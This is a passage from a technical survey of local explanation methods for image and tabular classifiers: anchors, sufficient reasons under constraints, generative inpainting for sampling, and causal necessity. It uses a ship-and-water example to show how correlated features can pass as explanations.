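On the census data the gap disappeared, with an average SDP of 0.98 for anchors and 0.97 for sufficient explanations of similar size. This agrees with the tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which anchors for tabular data kept their precision on real rows.

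### When the generator restores the water

For photographs, researchers usually replace the circuit with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Wäldchen and colleagues show how this can hide a fault, using the example of a classifier that recognises boats only by the water. Someone unaware of this takes a picture of a ship, fixes the ship's pixels, deletes everything else and uses the generator to fill in the rest. The generator was trained on photographs in which ships are always on water, so it adds water around the ship. The classifier then outputs "boat", and the ship's pixels appear to be sufficient.

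The test puts back the feature whose absence would have revealed that the classifier relies on it. Wäldchen and colleagues expect the same problem with the horse pictures and their copyright tags. A generator that has learned to associate the two will add a tag to any picture containing a horse, so a classifier that uses only the tags will appear to recognize horses.

These are illustrations rather than experiments, but the reasoning is sound. If the classifier and the generator learned from the same images, they may have learned the same accidental correlation, and the check is then least reliable when it is most needed.

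Classifiers appear to learn such links from real photographs. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a jay that a classifier labelled "little blue heron". The explanation method returned "wetland habitat", and most of the training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands. A generator trained on those pictures would probably also place herons in wetlands, which would hide the classifier's reliance on the habitat.

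Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the problem to a distribution that contains stronger correlations than the real world does. That is one cause, and more representative data would help. If a collection has no ships in dry dock because nobody photographed any, adding such photographs can lead the generator to leave out the water sometimes. But most ships really are on water, so a generator that reproduced the world perfectly would still put water around most of them, and "ship" would pass as an anchor whenever that share reached τ.

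### How much coverage a correlate can gain

Data-distribution sampling lets a correlate pass the precision test, and the search may then prefer it for its coverage. There is a limit to how large this advantage can be. Suppose the model outputs "boat" exactly when *W* is true, where *W* means that the picture contains water. Let *S* be the correlate, the ship. The precision of *S* is the share of ship pictures that contain water:

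$$\mathrm{prec}(S)=P(W\mid S)=\frac{P(W\cap S)}{P(S)}\le\frac{P(W)}{P(S)}$$

The inequality holds because pictures with both water and a ship can't outnumber pictures with water. If *S* reaches the threshold, its precision is at least τ, and so

$$P(S)\le\frac{P(W)}{\tau}$$

At τ = 0.95, the correlate can cover at most about 5% more inputs than the cause (1/0.95 ≈ 1.053). Water appears in 0.48 of the invented collection, so no rule with coverage above 0.505 can pass. "Ship" has a coverage of 0.50, close to that limit. At a threshold of 0.8, a correlate could cover up to 25% more inputs than the cause.

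So a correlated feature can rank first only by a narrow margin here, though one extra picture is enough. A user shown the best few rules instead of just one would therefore see "water" close behind "ship" and could test both by editing the image.

At τ = 1, the limit becomes *P*(*S*) ≤ *P*(*W*), so the ship can no longer have higher coverage than the water. The ship may still be a valid anchor if every ship in the data is afloat. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that anchors with a precision of exactly 1 are informative even about decision trees of unlimited size, while less precise anchors need not be. A perfect "ship" rule means that practically every ship picture in the data gets the output "boat", but it doesn't show whether the model uses the ship.

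The 5% limit also assumes that a rule can state the model's whole condition, which is often false. Suppose a different model outputs "boat" if there is water *or* a sail, each of which appears in 0.24 of the pictures, never together. No anchor can express "water or sail", because all of an anchor's conditions must hold. The rules "water" and "sail" each cover 0.24, while "ship" can cover up to 0.48/0.95 = 0.505, more than twice as much. Even at τ = 1 it can cover 0.48. When any of several features can cause the same output, a feature correlated with all of them can have much higher coverage than each cause.

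### Too few matching examples

The obvious way to check that a sampler draws the free features in the right proportions is to collect real inputs with the same fixed features and look at the rest. This is easy in the invented collection, which has 500 pictures marked "ship". In real photographs, however, a feature is a patch of particular pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a patch large enough to indicate the class will almost certainly appear only once in a dataset, so the only match is the photograph being explained.

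A sampler for photographs therefore has to generalise from similar patches, and nobody can check its accuracy by counting matches. It may put water around 96% of ships when the right figure is 90%, and at τ = 0.95 that error decides whether "ship" is an anchor. Drawing more samples doesn't correct this, because they all come from the same sampler.

Tables have a milder version of this problem. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) needs the same conditional distributions to compute SHAP scores, and notes that they are usually unknown. It samples from models pretrained to work on many different tables. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a simpler method, which finds the *k* training rows closest to the input in the fixed columns and takes the free values from those rows. If the rule fixes an age of 41 and an income of $52,300, there may be no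 exact match, but people aged 40 or 42 with similar incomes are close enough.

Borrowing from neighbours works best when the rule fixes few columns. With 15 fixed columns, even the closest rows may differ a lot from the input. The free values at least come from real people, but they also carry the correlations of the real data, so this method would accept "ship", as the circuit does.

### Inpainting the rest of the picture

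*Inpainting* means filling a hole in a picture so that the result looks natural. Chang and colleagues used it to look for the smallest region of an image that keeps the classifier's score high when a generator fills in the rest. The region is close to an anchor for images, although the method uses the classifier's confidence and has no precision threshold.

They compared six ways of filling the free pixels, three crude and three generative, on 1,971 ImageNet pictures. They measured error as the share of each explanation that lay outside a box drawn around the labelled object. The strongest generator had the lowest error.

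I don't think this measure can settle which kind of filling is better, because it relies on the classifier recognising the object from the object itself. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, the correct explanation lies mostly outside the box. A generator that restores the water would allow the explanation to stay inside the box and score well even though it is wrong.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built an inpainter into three existing methods, including LIME. They paired each classifier with an inpainter trained on the same dataset, which is the situation Wäldchen and colleagues warn about. A more basic problem was that when they kept only the bird in 50 photographs, the inpainter painted feathers and beaks into the background. It had learned to fill a hole from its surroundings, which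 is a different task from generating a background for an object.

The inpainter has this same difficult task when an anchor fixes parts of an object. If it adds extra feathers to the background, a classifier would probably be more likely to output the name of a bird, so the anchor's precision would be overestimated.

The inpainter was much better at the reverse task of removing the bird. Agarwal and Nguyen filled the bird's outline in 1,000 pictures in four ways and measured how often a classifier still named the right species.

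| What replaced the bird | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original picture) | 92.3% |
| A blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Plain grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring and grey filling left the bird's shape visible, which explains some of the correct answers and supports the complaint that crude fillings can leave evidence behind. But random noise, the least realistic filling, removed more evidence than inpainting did. Making a picture realistic is a different goal from removing the evidence, and a realistic background may itself contain clues.

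David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, put a generator into the anchor search. Newer work mostly uses diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, often following a written description. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, one such model, to replace between 10% and 50% of an image. The limit is 50% because beyond that the model often just adds another object of the requested class. Anchors frequently leave more than half of an image free, so a diffusion model filling in the free part could similarly add a second boat to a picture of a boat.

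*MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier to guide a diffusion model's edits towards a picture that gets a different prediction. This is a good way to look for an exception to a rule, but it can't estimate the rule's precision, because pictures chosen for changing the prediction are not a random sample. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative filling constrains the altered images too much, and instead uses knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations among the real ones.

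### A generator trained on other data

Defenders of this view can reply to the ship and water example that the generator doesn't have to learn from the classifier's training data. Stable Diffusion learned from a far larger and more varied collection of images, which presumably includes ships in dry dock and horses without copyright tags. An accidental correlation in one small dataset would then have little effect on the images it generates.

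The reply is convincing for the copyright tag, which is peculiar to one collection, but less so for water, because ships are mostly afloat in other collections too. If 90% of the ships that a generator produces are on water, the rule "ship" has a precision of 0.90 for the classifier that relies on water, so the rule fails. If the share is 97%, it passes. What we conclude about the classifier would then depend on which pictures someone else collected to train the generator.

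Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used Stable Diffusion, a broadly trained image generator, to test a program that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska. They took 44 pictures in which the program had detected seals, cut out the animals and pasted them into 15 new generated environments, from beaches to offices. The program missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 resulting pictures.

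If we read this as a test of the rule "seal", its precision was 618/660 = 0.936, just short of 0.95. Precision varied widely with the background. It was 0.78 for beaches, rocks and winter scenes, and 0.975 for the other twelve backgrounds. Those first three account for 29 of the 42 failures but only 132 of the pictures. So the rule would pass if we tested it on offices, cities and deserts, but fail on beaches and rocks, where a seal is much more likely to be.

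This is good evidence that the program doesn't need the usual background of ice and water. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues removed the seals and painted in a plausible background, the detections disappeared in 36 of the 44 pictures, which supports the same conclusion. The researchers broke the link between seals and ice by having Stable Diffusion paint each background on an empty canvas, with no seal to suggest the surroundings. This is independent replacement with realistic parts. The generator's wide training didn't break the link by itself, and if asked to complete a picture around a seal, it might well have chosen ice and water.

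They also used the generator to replace the seals with boats, but it produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 pictures, and the program labelled half of those boats as seals. Sometimes two similar edits gave opposite results. A changed prediction can therefore come from a small flaw in the generated image.

Computing time is another obstacle. According to a figure cited by Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, Stable Diffusion takes five days to produce 50,000 images on one powerful graphics processor. At that rate, the 2,700 or so samples needed to certify a single rule with a precision of 0.96 would take about six and a half hours, and an anchor search compares many rules. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend this kind of editing for occasional checks, such as examining failures before a system goes into use.

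## The view that a rule must hold without exception

Some researchers avoid the choice between sampling distributions by using logic instead of probability. They accept a rule only if the prediction stays the same for every possible combination of values of the features the rule doesn't mention. Rules that pass this test and have no unnecessary conditions are called *sufficient reasons*, and *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) builds a theory of classifiers' decisions on them. In one of its examples, a classifier admits a student named Susan, and one sufficient reason is that she passed the entrance exam and has a high grade point average. Any other applicant with those two features would also be admitted.

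In the notation of the last two sections, a set *S* of fixed features is sufficient for the prediction *f*(*x*) if

$$f(x_S,z_F)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } z_F$$

A set of feature values that guarantees the prediction is a sufficient reason if it is also minimal, meaning that the prediction could change if any one of those features were allowed to vary. Logicians call such a set a *prime implicant*, and many newer papers call it an *abductive explanation*.

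A sufficient reason has precision 1 under every sampling distribution. Precision is an average of ones and zeros, weighted by the sampling distribution, and for a sufficient reason every term is a one. Its precision is therefore the same whether the samples come from mixed rows, circuits or image generators.

### A classifier with three features

Wäldchen and three co-authors use a small classifier as an illustration in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019):

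$$\Phi(x)=\neg x_3\,\vee\,(x_1\wedge x_2)$$

The output is 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, or if *x*₃ is 0. The table lists every rule for the input (1, 1, 0), which has output 1.

| Fixed features | Combinations that keep the output | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | no | – |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 3 of 4 | no | – |
| *x*₂ = 1 | 3 of 4 | no | – |
| *x*₃ = 0 | 4 of 4 | yes | yes |
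| *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1 | 2 of 2 | yes | yes |
| *x*₁ = 1, *x*₃ = 0 | 2 of 2 | yes | no |
| *x*₂ = 1, *x*₃ = 0 | 2 of 2 | yes | no |
| all three | 1 of 1 | yes | no |

There are two sufficient reasons here, one twice as long as the other, so a minimal sufficient reason isn't necessarily the shortest. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, point out that a classifier can have one sufficient reason with a single feature and others with all the features but one, as happens here.

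*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a simple way to find an abductive explanation. The method starts with all the features fixed and goes through them in turn, freeing each one if those still fixed are sufficient for the prediction. For (1, 1, 0), freeing *x*₁ and then *x*₂ leaves *x*₃ = 0. If we try *x*₃ first, the result is *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1. The reason the user sees therefore depends on the order in which the features are tried.

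A feature that never affects the model's output can't belong to a sufficient reason, because a sufficient reason must be minimal. Suppose a sufficient set includes "ship", but ships never affect the output. Take any input that has the set's other features but no ship. Adding a ship makes the input satisfy the whole rule, so it gets the prediction. Adding the ship can't have changed the output, so the input gets the same prediction without it. The set is therefore still sufficient without "ship", so it wasn't minimal.

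In the invented ship collection, the rule "ship" fails because the model doesn't output "boat" for a ship on land. The only sufficient reason is "water". This would be true even if all 500 ships in the collection were afloat, because a ship without water would still be a possible combination of values.

Anchors do not give this protection. The features a decision tree tests on the path to a prediction are always a sufficient set for that prediction. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) found that anchors for decision trees often include features that are not on the path.

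### The price of the last few per cent

Wang and colleagues used the census data to measure what an explanation loses when it must be exact. They cut the data to 11 features so that they could find the shortest exact rules by brute force. The table compares these rules with anchors and with Wang and colleagues' probabilistic explanations of different sizes. The last column converts the average log-probabilities they reported into shares, again assuming natural logarithms.

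| Explanation | Average number of features | Same-decision probability | Typical share of people it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic, 1 feature | 1.00 | 0.88 | 10.8% |
| Probabilistic, 2 features | 2.00 | 0.95 | 2.1% |
| Anchor | 2.02 | 0.98 | 1.4% |
| Probabilistic, up to 3 features | 2.99 | 0.98 | 0.85% |
| Probabilistic, up to 4 features | 3.96 | 0.99 | 0.36% |
| Exact | 4.30 | 1.00 | 0.08% |

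An exact rule needed 39% of the features on average, more than twice the 18% that were enough for a precision of about 0.95. A typical exact rule covered about one person in 1,200, compared with one in 48 for a rule with two features. Some of this loss of coverage may be avoidable, because the brute-force search looked for the shortest exact rules, not the ones that cover the most people.

Wang and colleagues expect the gap to widen with more features or more complex models. Blanc and colleagues note that in extreme cases a rule that fixes a single feature can have an error of 0.01, while the only exact rule fixes every feature. For example, suppose a model has 11 yes-or-no features and answers "yes" whenever the first is 1, except for the ten inputs in which exactly one of the other features is 0. The input to explain has all 11 features set to 1. Fixing the first feature leaves 1,024 combinations,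 of which 10 are exceptions, so the rule's precision is 0.990 if all combinations count equally. But leaving any feature free lets the answer change, so an exact rule has to fix all 11.

The ten extra conditions are worth having if those ten inputs could occur, but not if they are combinations like "male" and "wife".

### Why short rules are hard to find

Even checking whether a given set is sufficient can be slow. With 40 free yes-or-no features, there are about a trillion combinations, and any of them could be an exception. Cooper and Amgoud cite a proof that this check is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a logic solver searches for an exception directly, which is often much faster than trying every combination.

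The problem remains hard when the required precision is relaxed. Wäldchen et al. proved that deciding whether any set of features up to a given size reaches a given precision is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete. A proposed solution to an ordinary NP problem is easy to check, but checking a proposed set here means determining what share of the combinations of values for the other features keep the prediction, which is itself a hard counting problem.

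One might settle for a set that is not much larger than the smallest. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) also rules this out in general. With *d* features, and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of

$$d^{\,1-\alpha}$$

of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. To see how weak a guarantee this excludes, take an image of 784 pixels and α = 0.1. The factor is then about 400, so an algorithm that returned the whole image when two pixels were enough would still be within it.

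The proofs use logical circuits, but the results carry over to neural networks because a network can imitate a circuit. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. The small classifier above can be written with two of them:

$$\Phi=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_3-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)\big)$$

These are worst-case results, so networks trained on real data may be easier to explain than the ones in the proofs.

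Blanc and colleagues found a fast algorithm by relaxing the requirements. It may fail on a small share of inputs, and its guarantee compares the size of its rules with the average size of the smallest exact rules across all inputs, not with the best rule for each input. The guarantee also assumes yes-or-no features and gives every combination of feature values equal weight.

The algorithm adds features one by one, like the greedy anchor search, but it chooses them differently. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and ignores the other 18. Fixing any single feature gives a precision of 0.5, whether the model uses it or not, so the greedy anchor search has no basis for choosing among them and may add all 18 irrelevant features. Blanc and colleagues instead measure how often random changes to the input alter the output. If each feature flips with probability 0.1,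 this model's output changes 18% of the time. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers this to 10%, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 18%.

Their limit on the size of the rule doesn't grow with the number of features, but combining the steps of their proof gives a limit of more than 10⁷⁰ features, with both error rates at 0.05 and constant factors ignored. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that for images of reasonable size, the guarantee covers only rules that fix the whole image. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but a user who counts on that is relying on a heuristic, as with anchors.

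### Run times on neural networks

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) computed exact and probabilistic rules for binarised neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. The probabilistic rules had to reach a precision of 0.99. The search returns a rule from which no single pixel can be removed, because finding the smallest rule would take too long.

| Digits | Exact rule: pixels | Seconds | Rule with precision 0.99: pixels | Seconds | Searches that ran out of time |
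|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 0.51 | 10.1 | 345 | 11 |
| 1 and 6 | 25.6 | 0.52 | 9.0 | 126 | 0 |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 0.47 | 12.0 | 28 | 0 |
| 1 and 8 | 29.3 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 150 | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 29.6 | 0.48 | 12.6 | 169 | 0 |
| 3 and 8 | 29.7 | 0.48 | 11.8 | 118 | 0 |

Allowing exceptions in 1% of cases shortened the rules to between 35% and 65% of the length of the exact ones, but finding them took about 60 to 680 times as long. The weaker requirement takes longer to check because a solver can reject an exact rule as soon as it finds one exception, but has to estimate how many exceptions a probabilistic rule has.

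The shorter rules are also not unique. When the search started from a different, larger kind of exact explanation (28 to 48 pixels), it found rules of about the same length that used different pixels. Two people could therefore explain the same prediction with the same precision but point to different parts of the digit.

The half-second time is for binarised networks, which are unusually easy to translate into logic. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) instead trains neural networks to provide concise sufficient reasons themselves, rather than searching for them afterwards. As with the Connect Four agents, this doesn't help someone who must explain an existing network.

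### How "ship" becomes an exact reason

Checking every combination also means checking inputs that could never occur. *Hard to Explain* (2024) gives the example of a classifier for the digits 0 and 1. A set of pixels may be sufficient for all real images of these digits and still fail the test because of some meaningless pattern in the free pixels. The remedy is to exclude impossible inputs with constraints such as "only women can be pregnant", as Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues did when they retested anchors.

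Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the output for an impossible input as something that doesn't matter. A rule passes if every input it covers either gets the right prediction or is impossible. Suppose we add the constraint "every ship comes with water" to the model that outputs "boat" exactly when there is water:

| Ship | Water | Model's output | Output under the constraint |
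|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | boat | boat |
| yes | no | not boat | doesn't matter |
| no | yes | boat | boat |
| no | no | not boat | not boat |

The rule "ship" covers the top two rows. The model outputs "boat" for one, and the other no longer counts, so "ship" is now an exact reason for that output, even though the model ignores ships. The earlier proof required adding a ship to any picture. It fails because adding a ship to a picture without water now gives an impossible input, and the model's output on that input no longer counts against the rule.

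Gorji and Rubin prove that constraints never make the shortest reason longer and sometimes make it shorter. They consider this an advantage, because a reason shouldn't repeat what the constraints already imply. In one of their examples, a company's classifier shortlists graduates by the courses they took. It accepts someone who took Logic and Knowledge Representation, but not someone who took only Knowledge Representation. The university's requirements rule out the second case, so "took Knowledge Representation" becomes a complete reason. An employer who read this would not learn that the classifier also checks other courses.

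The effect is stronger in the example from noughts and crosses. A decision tree predicts whether X has won, and the board shows three Xs in the top row. With constraints for legal play, there are 46 exact reasons for the prediction. One consists of three empty squares and an O in a corner, and includes no Xs.

Explanations based on correlated features can greatly outnumber the one based on the real cause. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that copies its last feature, under a constraint that this feature is 1 exactly when about half or more of the others are. With 11 features, the output must be 1 if any five of the other ten are 1. When all 11 are 1, 252 exact reasons consist entirely of features the classifier doesn't use, and only one contains the feature it copies.

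### Choosing among exact reasons

Gorji and Rubin give the user every reason that covers a different set of cases. In a study of 6,945 patients with head injuries, they explained a decision tree's prediction that one patient would recover well. Two of the exact reasons shared the same two medical conditions, but one added "in the first of seven age groups" and the other added "not in the sixth or seventh age group". The first is shorter and the second applies to more patients, and Gorji and Rubin see no general ground for preferring either. The constraint does no harm here because a patient belongs to exactly one age group by definition.

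Cooper and Amgoud use coverage to remove superfluous reasons. They discard an exact rule if another exact rule covers all the same possible inputs and some more. This works in the table above, where it discards "ship" and keeps "water", because "ship" covers only pictures with both a ship and water, while "water" also covers pictures with water but no ship. The method also removes all 252 correlates from their own example.

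But in the invented collection, water never appears without a ship. If that were also a constraint, the two rules would have the same coverage, as they do whenever all 500 ships are afloat. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition would then keep one of the two, but not necessarily "water".

The method can even produce the wrong rule. The model from the last section outputs "boat" if a picture contains water or a sail. Suppose that every picture of a ship contains exactly one of these, and that neither appears without a ship. For a picture of a ship on water, "ship" and "water" are then both exact reasons. "Ship" covers every picture that "water" does, plus those with a sail, so "water" is superfluous by Cooper and Amgoud's definition. The only reason left is "ship", a feature the model does not use.

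This method is also slower, because checking that no other exact rule has wider coverage is harder in the worst case than checking sufficiency. Cooper and Amgoud therefore suggest testing rules only on a sample of inputs, which is fast and works for black-box models. However, two such rules can contradict each other on a new input. For example, one might conclude from a sample with a mouse and an eagle that giving milk guarantees the answer "mammal" and laying eggs guarantees "not a mammal", but a platypus does both.

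Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues are more open about where a reason comes from, because their software reports which constraints an explanation relied on. These constraints are regularities that they find by treating each feature in turn as the label and looking for short if-then rules that predict it without error. The explanation "ship" would come with the note "if ship, then water", and a user who had seen a dry dock would know not to trust it.

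This is the most useful of the three responses for finding a correlate, although it works only if someone reads the note and recognizes the mistake. A constraint learned from data may also be false. If all 500 ships in a collection are afloat, the true share of ships on land could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A rule based on that constraint is exact only for the pictures in the collection.

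Defenders of exact rules could accept only constraints that are true by definition, such as "a patient has one age". A ship on land would then count as possible, so "ship" would fail. This works well for tables, where people can write such constraints by hand. It helps little with photographs, because hardly any pattern of pixels is impossible by definition. The solver would still have to consider every meaningless pattern, and the rules would have to fix enough pixels to hold for all of them.

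## The view that a sufficient set is not yet a cause

A rule can hold without exception and still name a feature that could change without affecting the prediction. The small classifier from the last section outputs 1 if *x*₃ is 0 or if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), its shortest exact reason is *x*₃ = 0. But if we change only *x*₃, the output is still 1, because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1. So *x*₃ = 0 guarantees the prediction but doesn't cause it, because changing a cause alone has to change the output.

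Some researchers therefore want the features named in an explanation to be *necessary* as well as sufficient, meaning that changing them changes the prediction. An anchor search checks only for sufficiency, which is why the anchor "bittersweet" did not help Hase and Bansal's users predict what the model would do without the word. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues argue that a good explanation needs both properties.

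### Causes that act only together

The simplest test of necessity is whether something is a *but-for cause*, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. Mothilal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 when 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ is at least 0.5. If all three features are 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting *x*₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and changes the output, so *x*₁ is a but-for cause. Setting *x*₂ to 0 lowers it only to 0.5, which is still enough. Yet *x*₁ isn't sufficient, because it contributes only 0.4.

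The but-for test has trouble with backups. For the input (1, 1, 0) to the small classifier, no single feature passes it, although the features together clearly produced the output. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this by allowing sets of features to be causes. In the version that Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use, a set of feature values is an *actual cause* of an output if it meets three conditions:

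1. The input has these values, and the model gives this output.
2. Some change to these values changes the output, possibly while we hold certain other variables at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

For the input (1, 1, 0), the output has two actual causes: the pair *x*₁ and *x*₃, and the pair *x*₂ and *x*₃. Changing both features in either pair turns the output to 0, but changing only one of them does not. So *x*₃ is part of an actual cause, even though it isn't a but-for cause.

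Holding other variables at their actual values matters when the variables affect one another. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw isn't a but-for cause. It still counts as an actual cause, because the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit it. Chockler and Halpern describe an image with the same structure, in which switching on one pixel switches off another. Real images may contain such links, and Chockler and Halpern know of no explanation method that accounts for them.

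Chockler and Halpern require an explanation to be sufficient in every context under consideration, which for a classifier means every input in some chosen set. It must also have no unnecessary features, and at least one of its features must be part of an actual cause. They prove that the last requirement follows from the other two if the features can take any combination of values and some combination changes the output. This is because a smallest change to the input that changes the output must include at least one of the explanation's features. If it left them all unchanged, they would still guarantee the original output.

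Exact rules thus pass a weak causal test automatically, provided that every combination of values counts as possible. The constraint "every ship comes with water" breaks this assumption, which is how "ship" could become an exact reason in the last section. Chockler and Halpern see no obvious counterpart to their theorem for rules that hold only with high probability, so the theorem does not apply to anchors.

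Mothilal and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which some part of the explanation must be an actual cause without being combined with features outside the explanation. Chockler and Halpern object that this rules out reasonable explanations. Suppose three people can vote for a candidate, and one vote is enough to win. "A voted for the candidate" seems a good explanation of a win. But if C did too, changing A's vote alone makes no difference, so the stricter definition rejects this explanation and accepts only all three votes together. Similarly, a classifier might recognise a cat by its ears and nose, by its tail and hind paws, or by its front paws and fur. Under the stricter definition, none of these is an explanation without the others.

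I find the objection convincing when the question is what was enough for the label "cat". But "ears and nose" is still little help in working out what would change the label, because the classifier would also recognise the cat without them.

### Necessity by observation and by editing

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both properties as probabilities. If *c*(*z*) = 1 means that the input *z* satisfies a rule *c*, and *y* is the prediction, then

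$$PS(c,y)=P\big(f(z)=y\mid c(z)=1\big),\qquad PN(c,y)=P\big(c(z)=1\mid f(z)=y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency (*PS*) equals an anchor's precision. The probability of necessity (*PN*) is the share of inputs satisfying the anchor's rule among those that receive the prediction being explained.

Pearl defines necessity differently. Take the cases in which a feature has the value *x* and the outcome is *y*, and suppose that we had set the feature to another value *x′*. The probability of necessity is then the probability that the outcome would have been something else, *y′*:

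$$\mathrm{nec}(x,y)=P\big(y'_{x'}\mid x,y\big)$$

We can calculate *PN* by counting inputs, whereas Pearl's version requires an intervention, which for a classifier means editing the input.

The invented ship collection, in which the model uses only the water, shows how much this matters.

| Measure | Ship | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures with the feature that get "boat" (precision) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
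| Share of "boat" predictions whose picture has the feature (*PN*) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of pictures without the feature that don't get "boat" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of "boat" predictions that change if we remove only this feature | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If we remove the ship from the pictures and leave the water, none of the 480 predictions changes, so the ship isn't necessary for them. It looks perfectly necessary in the original collection because the model never outputs "boat" for a picture without a ship, but none of those pictures contains water. We therefore have to make pictures of water without a ship to test whether the model needs the ship.

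*PN* could not have exposed the ship, because it depends only on precision, coverage and how common the prediction is. If all of them use the same distribution, then

$$PN(c,y)=\frac{\mathrm{prec}(c)\,\mathrm{cov}(c)}{P(f(z)=y)}$$

For "ship" this is 0.96 × 0.50/0.48 = 1.00. A user who already knows that a rule has high precision and coverage therefore learns nothing about causes from its *PN*. The *PN* does give the share of the model's "boat" predictions that the rule accounts for, which can be useful. Watson and colleagues accept both kinds of necessity and deny that the non-causal kind is a mistake.

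Editing is also ambiguous, because changing one feature can change others. Watson and colleagues compared two ways of reversing a model's unfavourable credit prediction for a 23-year-old man. When they changed the inputs independently, every option that involved his age also changed his housing or savings, but when they let changes spread through an assumed causal diagram, making him 24 was enough by itself. Similarly, if removing a ship from the scene meant the photographer would have stood somewhere else, the water could disappear too, and the ship would look necessary again. We have to hold the other inputs fixed to find out which features the model uses.

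### One criterion for both properties

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two properties in a single score. Let *f*<sub>S</sub>(*x*) be the model's average output when the features in *S* keep their values and the others come from a reference distribution. If we fix nothing, we get the baseline *f*<sub>∅</sub>. Let *S*<sup>c</sup> stand for the features outside *S*. The two errors are

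$$\Delta_{\mathrm{suf}}=\big|f(x)-f_S(x)\big|,\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{nec}}=\big|f_{S^c}(x)-f_\emptyset(x)\big|$$

A set is nearly sufficient if fixing it reproduces the original output. It is nearly necessary if fixing everything except the set leaves the average output near the baseline we would expect if we knew nothing about the input. The combined score is a weighted average of the two errors. With equal weights and a combined score of 0.05, neither error can be above 0.10.

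A set can be sufficient without being necessary if the remaining features also contain important information. Here are the errors for a picture with a ship and water. The output "boat" counts as 1 and anything else as 0, and the baseline is 0.48.

| Set | Data-distribution sampling: Δ<sub>suf</sub> | Δ<sub>nec</sub> | Independent replacement: Δ<sub>suf</sub> | Δ<sub>nec</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
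| ship | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| water | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ship and water | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With independent replacement, "water" passes both tests and "ship" fails both. With data-distribution sampling, the necessity test correctly rejects "ship", but it also rejects "water", because when we let the water vary and keep the ship, the sampler puts the water back in 96% of cases. Only the pair passes both tests, and it includes "ship", which the model doesn't use. Adding a second test therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a sampling distribution.

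### What the second test finds in practice

Watson and colleagues' method, LENS, tries every subset of features and returns all the smallest ones that reach the threshold. They compared it with anchors on a neural network that classifies film reviews. The network wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" as positive. The two-word anchor had a precision of 0.94 but did not include "forget". LENS found that replacing either "read" or "movie" was enough to make the prediction negative. Replacing "forget" with the neutral word "plate" was also enough, so the anchor had left out a word that was a cause of the prediction.

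A second text, "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", shows how much a claim of sufficiency depends on the replacements. The network correctly labelled it negative. The anchor contained six of the seven words, whereas LENS identified "choose" as sufficient by itself. In the LENS results, the prediction stayed negative when a placeholder replaced every word except "choose", but it reversed when the placeholder replaced only "better". "Choose" is therefore not sufficient in the strict sense of the last section.

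On German credit records, with τ = 0.9, the anchors for 14 of 100 cases missed the threshold, while LENS reached it every time. I wouldn't make much of this difference, because the anchor search ran with δ = 0.1, which allows about ten failures in 100, and 14 is within the range of chance. LENS also has to list every subset of features, so it can't handle photographs unless somebody first reduces them to a few meaningful parts.

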